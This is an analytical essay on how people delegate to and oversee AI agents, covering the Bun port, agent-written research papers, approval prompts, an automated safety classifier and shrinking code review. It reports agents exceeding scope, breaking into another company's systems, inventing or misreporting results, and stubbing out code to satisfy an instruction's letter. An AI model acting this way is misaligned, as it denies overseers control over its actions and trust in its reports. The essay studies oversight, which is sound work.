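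A commander can also state an intent and some limits and leave the means to the executor, which armies call mission command. For the billing migration, the order might be to move every customer to the new program without changing what anyone owes, sending invoices or touching the payment system. The agent could serve that purpose by adding a currency field, or by leaving the 300 accounts on the old program and reporting them. But it could also convert each balance to US dollars at that day's exchange rate, which arguably leaves the amount owed unchanged and might breach 300 contracts.

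Military technology researchers Elise Annett and James Giordano want to build a commander's intent into the software itself. Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* sets out their argument that human approval of a strike comes too late, because the software may already have positioned forces and ranked targets, leaving the person few options. Requiring approval for every earlier step would be too slow. Annett and Giordano propose translating the intent into constraints and weights that influence every decision the system makes. Slow-changing elements, such as the mission's purpose, would always influence decisions, while the weights would strengthen or dampen quick reactions depending on the situation.

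Their objection to late approval also applies to billing, since a manager who is asked only about the final switch must either accept the new program or waste two weeks of work. Their remedy, outlined in an opinion piece, shifts the difficulty to whoever has to turn "avoid unnecessary damage" into numbers, because that person makes part of the commander's decision.

In the third kind of order, the person writes the plan and the agent runs each step on request. *The Inverted Agent*, a blog post on product design, recommends this for lawyers, doctors and engineers handling an outage, who answer for the outcome and often know things the software cannot observe. The agent may suggest the next step but never starts it. In the billing migration, it would run step 12, report that 300 records don't fit, and wait for the engineer to decide. This is the closest of the three to a centaur, because the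 engineer sees the result of every step.

This arrangement is slower, since the work stops whenever the engineer is busy. An agent may also depart from the plan while appearing to follow it, by merging two steps, skipping one that looks unnecessary, or adding a currency field during step 12 because the records needed one. Even if the result is good, the engineer's plan no longer describes the program, and her later steps are based on a design the agent has changed without her knowledge. *The Inverted Agent* therefore recommends judging such an agent by whether it carried out each step faithfully, and holding the person who wrote the plan responsible for the success of the whole task.

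| | Full specification | Intent with limits | Plan run on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person writes | Objective, scope, constraints, tests, stopping conditions | The purpose and what is off limits | The steps and their order |
| What the agent chooses | How to meet the specification | The plan and the means | How to do one step |
| What it does with the 300 accounts | Stops if a condition covers them, otherwise guesses | Picks a solution within the limits | Reports them and waits |
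| Likely failure | A bad result that satisfies the written order | A permitted solution that nobody wanted | A step that changes the plan unnoticed |
| When the person is busiest | Before the work starts | When judging the result | Throughout |

A firm can combine these approaches, for example by giving the agent an intent for work on a test copy, where mistakes do little harm, and a step-by-step plan for moving live customers.

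### Why every order leaves something out

A more careful planner might have remembered the Canadian accounts, but could not have thought of every case like them. Twenty yes-or-no facts about an account, such as whether it has a discount, a second address or an unpaid balance, can combine in 2²⁰ ways, or just over a million. Most of these combinations never occur, but someone has to search the records to find out which do, and that search is part of the work the firm wanted to hand over.

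Economists call this wider difficulty the principal-agent problem. The principal delegates a task, and the agent, in this older sense of the word, is the employee, contractor or program that does it. The two know different things and may want different things, which causes trouble in three ways.

The first is hidden information. *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication* (Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues, 2024) lists twelve difficulties that people and AI agents have in keeping each other informed. A user has to tell the agent the goal, any preferences about how to reach it, and what to do differently next time. The agent has to tell the user what it can do, what it is about to do, whether it reached the goal, and what else it changed. The paper is conceptual and predates current agents, but users and agents still need to exchange this information. In the billing migration, the head of billing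 knows the terms of the Canadian contracts and the agent knows that the records don't fit, but neither has a reason to raise the subject until one learns what the other knows.

Hidden action is the second problem. The commander sees that a new program passes its tests, but not whether the agent disabled a test that kept failing or read customer data it didn't need. Bansal and colleagues give the example of an agent that fixes a bug but also removes an unrelated function.

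She could look, but the cost of checking is the third source of trouble. Suppose that reviewing one change takes $100 of an engineer's time, that she catches half of the faulty changes, and that a fault which reaches customers costs the firm $10,000. If *p* is the chance that a change is faulty, review pays for itself when

p × 0.5 × 10,000 > 100,

which means when more than 2% of changes are faulty. An agent with a fault rate of 5% is worth reviewing, and one with a rate of 1% is not. Yet 40 unreviewed changes at 1% still have about a one-in-three chance of including at least one fault. A firm can therefore be right to stop checking and still send out wrong invoices.

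Employers reduce the problem with bonuses, penalties and the threat of dismissal, which give workers a reason to care about the result. An AI agent earns nothing and has no job to lose. Its training has a comparable effect, but the developer controls that, not the firm with the billing program. The firm can only give better orders, set tighter limits and check more of the work.

### Porting Bun

A large software project from May 2026 shows how much one person can do with good instructions and checks that take little effort. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, is downloaded more than 22 million times a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust. Rust's compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, rejects many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust*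 (Sumner, 2026) describes how he did this in 11 days with a version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 that was not yet on sale. Sumner works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

Sumner's order was unusually complete, because the old program already defined what the new one should do in almost every case. He also spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each common pattern in Zig should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the conclusions into a guide. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest.

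At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code and two others looked for faults in it, without access to the first copy's reasoning. A fourth applied the corrections. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, this produced a complete draft in about two days, but none of it compiled.

Sumner's false starts exposed gaps in his instructions. About two minutes into the main run, some copies of Claude interfered with one another's work by using commands that set aside or discard unsaved changes, so he banned those commands. Later he asked Claude to get every part of the program to compile, and Claude replaced functions that would not compile with empty stand-ins, which met the instruction as written but defeated its purpose. Sumner told the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that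 needed a long comment to justify it, and the problem stopped within hours. In both cases he corrected the instructions rather than the code, an approach *The Executor Model* also favors.

Nobody could have read the million or so lines the port added, so Sumner relied on Bun's existing tests. These are written in TypeScript, which is neither the old version's language nor the new one's, so they worked on both. They make over a million checks on each of the three main operating systems. He merged the new version only after every test had passed on all platforms and he had confirmed that the tests had really run. He also read a good deal of the old and new code side by side, and checked that the reviewing copies were catching real discrepancies.

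The port would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or about 31 cents per line of the old program. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year. The team has since found and fixed 19 faults that the port introduced. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked for an error also added a file to a list. Rust leaves that kind of check out of the released version of a program, so the released version never added the file. In another, Claude never replaced a temporary number it had put in, which cut the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, fewer than some real projects needed.

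This account of an Anthropic model comes from an Anthropic employee, and one part of it has outside support. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs on Bun, so Anthropic does use the new version in a product. His finding doesn't confirm the cost, the estimate of a year or the number of faults.

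Sumner commanded the process instead of writing code. He spent most of the 11 days reading output and revising his instructions, which became more complete as each failure exposed another gap.

### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents much less complete instructions. They took the central questions of two papers on AI that were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. They asked an agent to answer each question with a paper good enough for a leading conference. One question concerned the personas a language model can take on and how to control them, and the other concerned how to detect shifts in the data fed to a certain kind of prediction model. The original authors, who had spent months on these questions, graded the agents' papers.

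Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for its own use of the model, computing power for experiments and access to the web. The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired failing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a fault in the surrounding software, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand had expected the agents to hit errors they could not resolve.

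The original authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on shifted data had been asked for a detector and tried six approaches in the first 14 hours. When none worked, it argued that no such detector could exist and wrote its paper about that instead.

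The agents also lost track of explicit instructions. Both papers exceeded the page limit. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, although their own reviewing tools kept rating the papers as too weak.

Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, which they disclose as a possible bias. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways when given one of the same tasks in different software.

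The orders probably explain much of the contrast with Bun. Sumner could define success by pointing to the old program and its tests. The research agents, asked for "a paper good enough for a leading conference", had to judge what was worth finding out and when the evidence was sufficient, and they failed at that. But Sumner also used a newer model, spent about 55 times as much money as each research agent could, and corrected the work continually. A research agent with similar supervision might have done better.

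### What AI companies report about their own research

Two AI companies have published figures on how much of their research AI now does. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's next target, an automated AI researcher by March 2028, would take over part of the commander's role because, according to Fortune (2026), it could set its own research questions.

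The intern still needs a good deal of supervision. OpenAI reports that over the last six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The figure covers only successes, so it doesn't measure how many failures a person might have prevented. An intervention could be anything from a short answer to a complete change of direction. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Even so, its researchers evidently often stay involved while an agent works on tasks of this length.

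Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. The company's staff supervise this work too, and it used its own models to make the ratings. The figure isn't comparable to OpenAI's, because Anthropic measured a share of all research work, while OpenAI measured the rate of intervention in tasks of a certain length.

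Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. This is fair, but it leaves outsiders dependent on what the companies publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that almost all the available information comes from patchy, voluntary releases. Kirgis and colleagues' experiment is much smaller than either company's data, but other researchers can inspect its reviews and much of the rest of its record.

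### GPT-6.1 Astra and the limits of an order

An agent that goes beyond its scope creates a hidden action, and one that misreports its work hides the action further. OpenAI found both problems in GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company had planned to release the model in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes went beyond its authorised task without checking back, and sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point.

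A commander who judges by results will have trouble discovering this, because the agent's report is often her main evidence of how it got those results. A test may reveal an ordinary error in the billing program, but if the agent changes the payment system and leaves that out of its summary, she has no reason to test the payment system.

The fault was tied to an improvement. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that the model had become better at avoiding "laziness", OpenAI's word for stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance keeping an agent within its scope with letting it push through obstacles. Suppose the agent in the billing migration lacks permission to open a file it needs. A lazy agent gives up, while an over-persistent one uses an administrator's password it found in another file. The firm wants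 an agent that tries every authorised route and then asks for permission.

A perfect score on one test of scope doesn't guarantee that a model will stay within its orders in situations the test leaves out, or that the next version will stay within its orders. After its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, without the safeguards used in the released product, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. These results gave OpenAI reason to think that it was making progress on scope, but it shelved the next version, GPT-6.1, within the month.

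OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November 2026 (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). The company says the model's slides, documents and spreadsheets follow the user's directions more closely (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). That claim is about the finished work, and an agent can produce exactly the spreadsheet a user asked for by means the user never authorised. Bloomberg also reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access, a limit that doesn't depend on the models following orders.

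### When the commander knows less than the executor

Sumner had written the first version of Bun himself, and the graders in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment were experts on the questions they had set. Many commanders know less about the work they delegate. The head of billing, for example, cannot read code, and she is about to put an agent in charge of 40 changes to it.

She can still judge much of the result. If the firm runs the old and new programs on last month's accounts and compares every invoice, she only needs to know what a correct invoice looks like. Bun's tests also checked what the program did, regardless of the language it was written in. The comparison will not show that the new program stores card numbers without protection, because that does not affect the invoices. To find such faults, she needs someone who can read the code and did not help write it.

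In research, a commander has no equivalent of the invoice to check. The two rejected papers might have impressed a non-expert, since they reported honest negative results and included code to reproduce them. One automated reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports. A commander who relied on that tool would have accepted work that the experts thought clearly inadequate.

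Stricter AI reviewers would have served her better. Kirgis and colleagues found that such reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, though they listed the fatal ones among many minor ones. They also rejected every draft they saw, and a reviewer that rejects everything is no more informative than one that approves everything. Since both papers were poor, the experiment cannot show whether these reviewers would have recognised a good one.

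Lack of expertise also limits the kind of order a commander can give. The head of billing can't write a full specification or a step-by-step plan for work she doesn't understand. She can state an intent, because she knows what her customers should experience, but an intent leaves the most to the agent's judgement. The agent could draft the specification and list its assumptions before it starts, much as Claude helped to write Sumner's guide. Sumner could tell whether the guide was right, but the head of billing could check only some of the agent's assumptions. If the agent wrongly assumed that all accounts are in US dollars, she could correct it, but she wouldn't recognise a mistaken assumption about how the database handles two payments at once.

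### When the executor gives orders of its own

An orchestrator, an agent that splits a task among other agents, is an executor to the person above it and a commander to its workers. The difficulties of giving orders therefore arise again between the agents, with no person present. For example, the head of billing may have told the orchestrator to leave the payment system alone. If the orchestrator omits that from its instructions to a worker, the worker can change the payment system without disobeying those instructions.

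This is a realistic risk, because long-running agents do lose instructions. The research agents acknowledged their rules at the start and later ignored them. Kirgis and colleagues attribute this partly to how agents condense the record of their earlier work when it gets too long. An orchestrator that loses a rule this way will leave it out of every later order.

Orchestrators can also catch errors. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which workers invented or misreported results, and the orchestrator, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five. These cases were found by people reading the logs, who may have missed other errors that both a worker and the orchestrator missed.

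The same experiment included a weaker safeguard. The researchers wanted the agents to explore for 48 hours before writing, but they let a subordinate agent waive the rule if it judged that the agents had explored enough. A limit barely constrains an executor that can ask its own subordinate for an exemption. In the billing migration, permission to touch the payment system should come from the head of billing or someone she has named, and a worker should never have wider access than the orchestrator that directs it. The head of billing will have to answer to customers for what that worker does, even though she never gave it an order and may not know it existed.

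## From teaming model to deployed agent: permissions, approvals and review

The division of work between people and a deployed agent depends largely on settings that determine what the agent can access, when it has to wait for a person's approval and what someone reviews afterwards. For example, the head of billing might tell an orchestrator to leave the payment system alone, and the orchestrator might fail to pass that on to the other agents. The lost instruction does much less harm if the firm has never given its agents a password for the payment system. Similarly, an engineer isn't working as a centaur if the settings let the agent deploy changes without her, even if the firm describes her role that way.

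### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) sorts agents into five levels, from least to most autonomous, and names each level after the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user, who may be a person or another agent.

An operator plans the work and makes the decisions, and the agent helps on request. In the billing migration, the engineer would list the changes and write the code, while the agent completed her lines or summarised an error log. It could suggest an action but not take it until she agreed. Feng and colleagues think this arrangement suits high-stakes work that needs expertise, and people who are learning a skill. This arrangement fails if the agent mistakes a matter of preference for a technical detail. For example, if the agent completes a line with code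 that rounds tax down, it has made a decision that belonged to the engineer, and she may not notice.

A collaborator shares the planning and the work. The engineer might keep the tax rules for herself and give the agent the address records, and she could edit its work or take over at any time. At first she won't know which tasks the agent does well, so she may divide them badly. Handing over half-finished work can also cause problems.

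When the user is a consultant in this scheme, the agent plans and works for long stretches and asks the user for expert knowledge, preferences and general direction. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to edit the work directly. This arrangement fails when the agent asks the wrong question or asks too late. If it first asks about currencies after making 30 of the 40 billing changes, it may have to redo most of them.

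The agent contacts an approver only when it needs a password, has failed, or is about to do something consequential. An agent writing a report asks a consultant what the report should look like, but asks an approver to confirm or reject a format it has already chosen. The best-known failure is rubber-stamping, in which the user approves requests without considering them. The agent may also not recognise that an action is consequential, and so never ask for approval. Feng and colleagues add that an agent with aims of its own could gradually persuade an inattentive user to approve risky actions.

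An observer can read the agent's logs and switch it off, but cannot otherwise influence it. The agent works around obstacles by itself, so small errors can build up over many steps. Switching it off helps only if the observer can spot the trouble in the logs in time. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They consider such agents justified when they work in a closed test environment, or when human intervention demonstrably makes the results worse, as it does when a reviewer fails the override condition.

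### Is autonomy a free choice?

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to act intentionally and depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day unsupervised. A firm can therefore restrict an agent by removing tools or by requiring it to ask before acting.

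Claude Code supports the claim, since the same model can ask before each command or run without prompts, depending on the mode. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also found that the longest 0.1% of turns, measured from when the agent starts working until it stops, nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds. The longest turns grew gradually, without jumps when new models came out, so capability alone probably doesn't explain the increase. Users may also have come to trust the agent more or given it more ambitious tasks.

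Commercial pressure limits this choice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August, new sessions on several paid plans would use an automated check instead of asking users to approve each action. Anthropic justified the change mainly on safety grounds, but it also reported that business customers who used the mode produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they enter the main program). The teams that adopted the mode may already have been more productive, so the figure doesn't show that auto mode caused the increase. It is still a strong selling point, and a rival whose agent keeps stopping to ask for approval will struggle to match it.

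More capable agents also lose more working time when they stop to ask for permission. An agent that needs correcting every few minutes loses little by asking as well, whereas one that could work through the night loses most of the night if it stops at eleven and nobody answers until morning. Developers can still make agents stop, but they have more incentive not to as agents become more capable.

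Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate with a given model, set of tools and environment. The developer would have to renew the certificate after changing any of these, which could mean several renewals a year for a product that always runs on the newest model.

However, their proposed test does not fully separate autonomy from capability. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds human involvement step by step until the agent's score passes a threshold. The amount of involvement needed determines the agent's level. An agent built to run alone but too weak to finish its tasks would therefore get a low level of autonomy.

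### Turning a role into settings

A firm can put a role into practice through five kinds of control. Tool permissions determine what the agent can read, change or send. Approval prompts make it wait before particular actions. Plan review lets a person accept or reject the agent's plan before it starts work. Checks after the fact include tests, code review and comparing old invoices with new ones. A stop button halts the work and is most useful if someone can then undo what the agent has done.

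These controls can vary from one action to the next. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers of actions. The agent may read and search files freely. It may edit files inside the project, since an engineer can inspect and reverse those edits later. Other actions, such as running commands, fetching web pages or changing files elsewhere, go to the automated check. If a firm sent the actions in this last tier to its engineer instead, she would be an observer while the agent searched files and an approver when it ran a command. This fits Hasan and colleagues' view that autonomy belongs to a situation, not to the agent.

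The table shows one reasonable way to set up each teaming model.

| | Centaur | Cyborg | Commander-and-executor | Reverse centaur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest user role | Operator or collaborator | Collaborator | Consultant, approver or observer | Approver, in appearance |
| Tool permissions | Read widely, change only what the person assigns | Person and agent edit the same files | Anything within scope, nothing outside it | Whatever the employer allows |
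| Approval prompts | Before each important change | Few, since the person sees edits as they happen | Only for irreversible actions or exceptions | Many, arriving at the machine's pace |
| Plan review | The person writes or edits the plan | Continuous | Before work starts | None by the worker |
| Checks after the fact | The person judges each result | A colleague who took no part | Tests against the goal | A signature against the clock |
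| Stop button | The person, who can also take over | The person | The commander, who may not be watching | The employer |
| Where the fit is loose | A consultant with the final say may also be a centaur | Feng's collaborators divide the tasks, and cyborgs do not | One model covers three roles | The roles leave out pace and blame |

The reverse centaur fits worst because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request, and a reverse centaur often reviews work that someone else requested. The settings also don't show whether the reviewer has all afternoon to answer the prompts or a quota of 60 an hour, so a firm has to check reviewers' workloads and who gets blamed for mistakes as well.

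In the cyborg column, a separate approval step adds little, because the person approving the work has already helped to shape it. A colleague who took no part is more likely to notice a mistake that the person and the agent made together.

### How people answer approval prompts

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. In an earlier engineering post, Anthropic put the approval rate for permission prompts at 93%.

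The approval rate alone cannot show whether people are still checking what they approve, as with the manager who approved all 40 billing changes. Anthropic paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers to see how they would respond to a dangerous command. The testers did coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never run.

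Testers rejected the commands only 13.6% of the time, whereas auto mode blocked 89% of them. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, and testers rejected six that auto mode had allowed. Testers caught about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue could explain this decline, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

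These people were not working on their own code and had less to lose than an engineer with live customer data, so engineers at work may catch more than 13.6% of dangerous commands. Even if they caught three times as many, they would still miss more than half. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, since it sells the product.

People may examine plans more closely because plans are rarer and show more of the intended result. Users often reject a plan simply because they want something else, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch dangers. Still, it suggests that people's attention is better used on a few large decisions than on hundreds of small ones. In the billing migration, an engineer who read the plan might ask about currencies, but she would learn little about them from a prompt to run a test.

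### From approver to observer

An approver can become an observer without deciding to stop supervising. Suppose an engineer clicks "don't ask again" on the agent's 60th request to run the same test. Later, to avoid prompts about harmless scripts, she writes a rule that lets the agent run any Python program. A Python program can also delete files or send data elsewhere, so her rule lets the agent do almost anything.

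Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some kind of shell command, and many of these rules were as broad as hers. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off altogether.

People also grant more autonomy as they gain experience. In Anthropic's earlier study, users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Some of this difference may arise because people who distrust the agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

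Anthropic interprets this as a change in oversight strategy rather than a loss of oversight, because experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Such a user is on the loop and has more control than Feng's observer because she can stop the agent, correct it and let it continue.

The reasons for interrupting are less reassuring. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). People who interrupt for these reasons are following the agent's progress, but they might not notice if it read a file it had no permission to open.

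*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study, also found that people could stay active in an exchange with an AI without reasoning about its content, and that they did not always notice when their oversight had slipped. One participant started checking again only after the AI cited an article that did not exist, which they said "snapped me out of it". Another said their coding skills were getting rusty, as Bainbridge would have predicted.

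Approving every step is also least practical on the hardest work. In nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, a person was involved in some way in 87% of those on the simplest tasks but only 67% of those on complex ones. Only 0.8% of all the actions, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A model made these classifications, and some of the actions may have been simulated. A firm that asked for approval only for actions like these would interrupt people far less often, and they might read each request before approving it.

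### Letting software do the approving

In auto mode, a model called a classifier does the approver's job, labeling each action as allowed or blocked. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decisions. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reasons about them. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries to find a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

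In the tests Anthropic published with the original design, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and let through 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the missed cases Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up" a pull request does not authorise an agent to overwrite the record of earlier changes. The classifier can therefore misjudge how much a request permits, as can the agent it supervises.

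The classifier also checks work that an orchestrator hands to another agent. The handover is the last point when it can compare the orchestrator's order with the person's original request. In the billing migration, this check might catch an orchestrator telling a worker to change the payment system, if the head of billing's instruction is still in the record.

Evidence from real use is weaker than evidence from the experiment. Anthropic looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged and found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and people chose their own mode, so they may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It described the original version of auto mode as arguably a step backwards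 for anyone who was already checking every action carefully.

A person using auto mode doesn't fit neatly into any of Feng's five roles. Software has replaced her as the approver, but she is more than an observer because she can redirect the agent, and it notifies her when the classifier keeps blocking its actions.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

Once an agent can work alone for half an hour, its supervisor has time for another. Researchers in robotics studied this problem two decades ago and called the number of robots one person could handle the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person then needs to get it working well again. The formula is

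fan-out = 1 + neglect time / interaction time.

Suppose a coding agent can work alone for 30 minutes between checks, and each check takes an engineer five minutes. While one agent works, she can check six others, so she can supervise seven in total. If each check takes 15 minutes, she can check only two others and supervise at most three.

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) describes the result as an upper bound for identical robots that work independently. At that bound, the engineer has no spare time, because seven five-minute checks fill the 35-minute cycle. The bound also leaves out two kinds of delay.

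Each time she returns to an agent, she has to work out what it has been doing. If that takes five minutes before a five-minute check, each visit lasts ten minutes and the limit falls from seven agents to four. Several agents may also need her at once, and some will then have to wait. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) found in drone simulations that including waiting times cut predicted capacity by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from operators losing track of the situation. Even when the drones needed attention only for exceptions, capacity fell by 36%. Reductions of that size would lower a limit of seven agents to two or four, though an engineer supervising code may lose track more or less easily than an operator supervising drones.

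*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) applies the queuing problem to agents. Two coding agents working for one person may both pause with a question, though only one may need a human answer. If the other could have found its answer in the project's tests, its question needlessly delays the agent that needs the person's help. An agent that asks early can work on other parts of the job while it waits, but it still takes up attention that another agent may need more.

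Fan-out also depends on the interface. *ParallelPilot* (2026) tested a program for monitoring several coding agents at once. Participants finished more work in less time with it and expected to comfortably supervise 1.44 more agents, though this was a guess, since most had little experience with parallel agents. Their sense of control rose, but not by a statistically significant amount, which suggests that they could keep more agents busy without necessarily directing them better.

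A more serious weakness of the formula is that neglect time is hard to measure for software agents. A robot that has driven into a rock has visibly stopped, so its neglect time is fairly easy to measure. An agent that has misunderstood a tax rule keeps writing code and passing its own tests, and its supervisor may not discover until much later that she should have stepped in after ten minutes. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time without making it more useful.

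The formula also doesn't account for how good a check is. Cutting the check from 15 minutes to five raises the limit from three agents to seven, whether the engineer has found a quicker way to spot faults or has stopped reading the code. A firm that rewards people for running more agents gives them a reason to skip reading the code.

### Twice the output, with fewer human reviews

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to review at one software company when output grew quickly. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis.

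| Measure | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly pull requests per active developer | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Output per developer rose 2.09 times, but AI may not account for all of that. When He et al. compared developers with coworkers in the same months, they estimated a gain of 1.46 times. Even this figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it. The gain was about 12% when a developer first used the tools and grew slowly from there. The company was also an unusually favourable setting, with unlimited access to the tools and many new projects.

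The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The share of pull requests that the company merged or closed without any human review rose from 11% to 32%, which implies that the number of unreviewed pull requests grew about ninefold.

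Reviewers did not treat AI-written code more lightly than other code. Among pull requests by the same author in the same month, those the company had labelled as AI-written were as likely as the others to get a human review, and they took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion. Reviewers as a group had run out of time, and the company sent more of the work through without human review.

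Revert rates, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly. This is the best evidence that the company lost little by reducing human review. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught as many faults as human reviewers had, or the earlier approvals had never caught many. But because the number of pull requests grew, reverts per developer still rose about 1.4 times, and customers are affected by how many faults reach them, not by the rate per pull request. He and colleagues add that reverts miss many defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain, so a stable revert rate rules out a sudden collapse in quality but not a slow decline.

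The evidence from open-source projects is less uniform. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations involved in AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with such traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. This gap disappeared once the analysis controlled for who was contributing. However, the rate was below 30% for people who ran fleets of agents. Their rate was only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so part of the difference comes from the people and projects involved.

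*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests produced by a person with AI closed without explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got theirs approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, the reverse of the pattern for work by people alone. AI-assisted work therefore seems to get less scrutiny when the author is less likely to know what the change might break.

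### Microsoft's four patterns

Microsoft, which sells AI tools for programming and office work, uses four patterns to describe the same shift. The final column shows which of Feng's roles is closest to each pattern.

| Pattern | What the person does | Unit of work | Closest user role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Writes, with suggestions from the AI | A line or function | Operator |
| Editor | Revises the AI's full draft | A feature | Collaborator |
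| Director | Sets the task and limits, then judges the result | A whole task or pull request | Consultant or approver |
| Orchestrator | Sets policy for several agents and handles exceptions | The whole list of pending work | Approver or observer |

Microsoft uses "orchestrator" to mean a person, not an agent that directs other agents. Unlike Feng's scheme, Microsoft's accounts for how much work a person has to approve at once. Two engineers may both be approvers, but one who approves a week's work has much more to understand before approving it than one who approves a single line.

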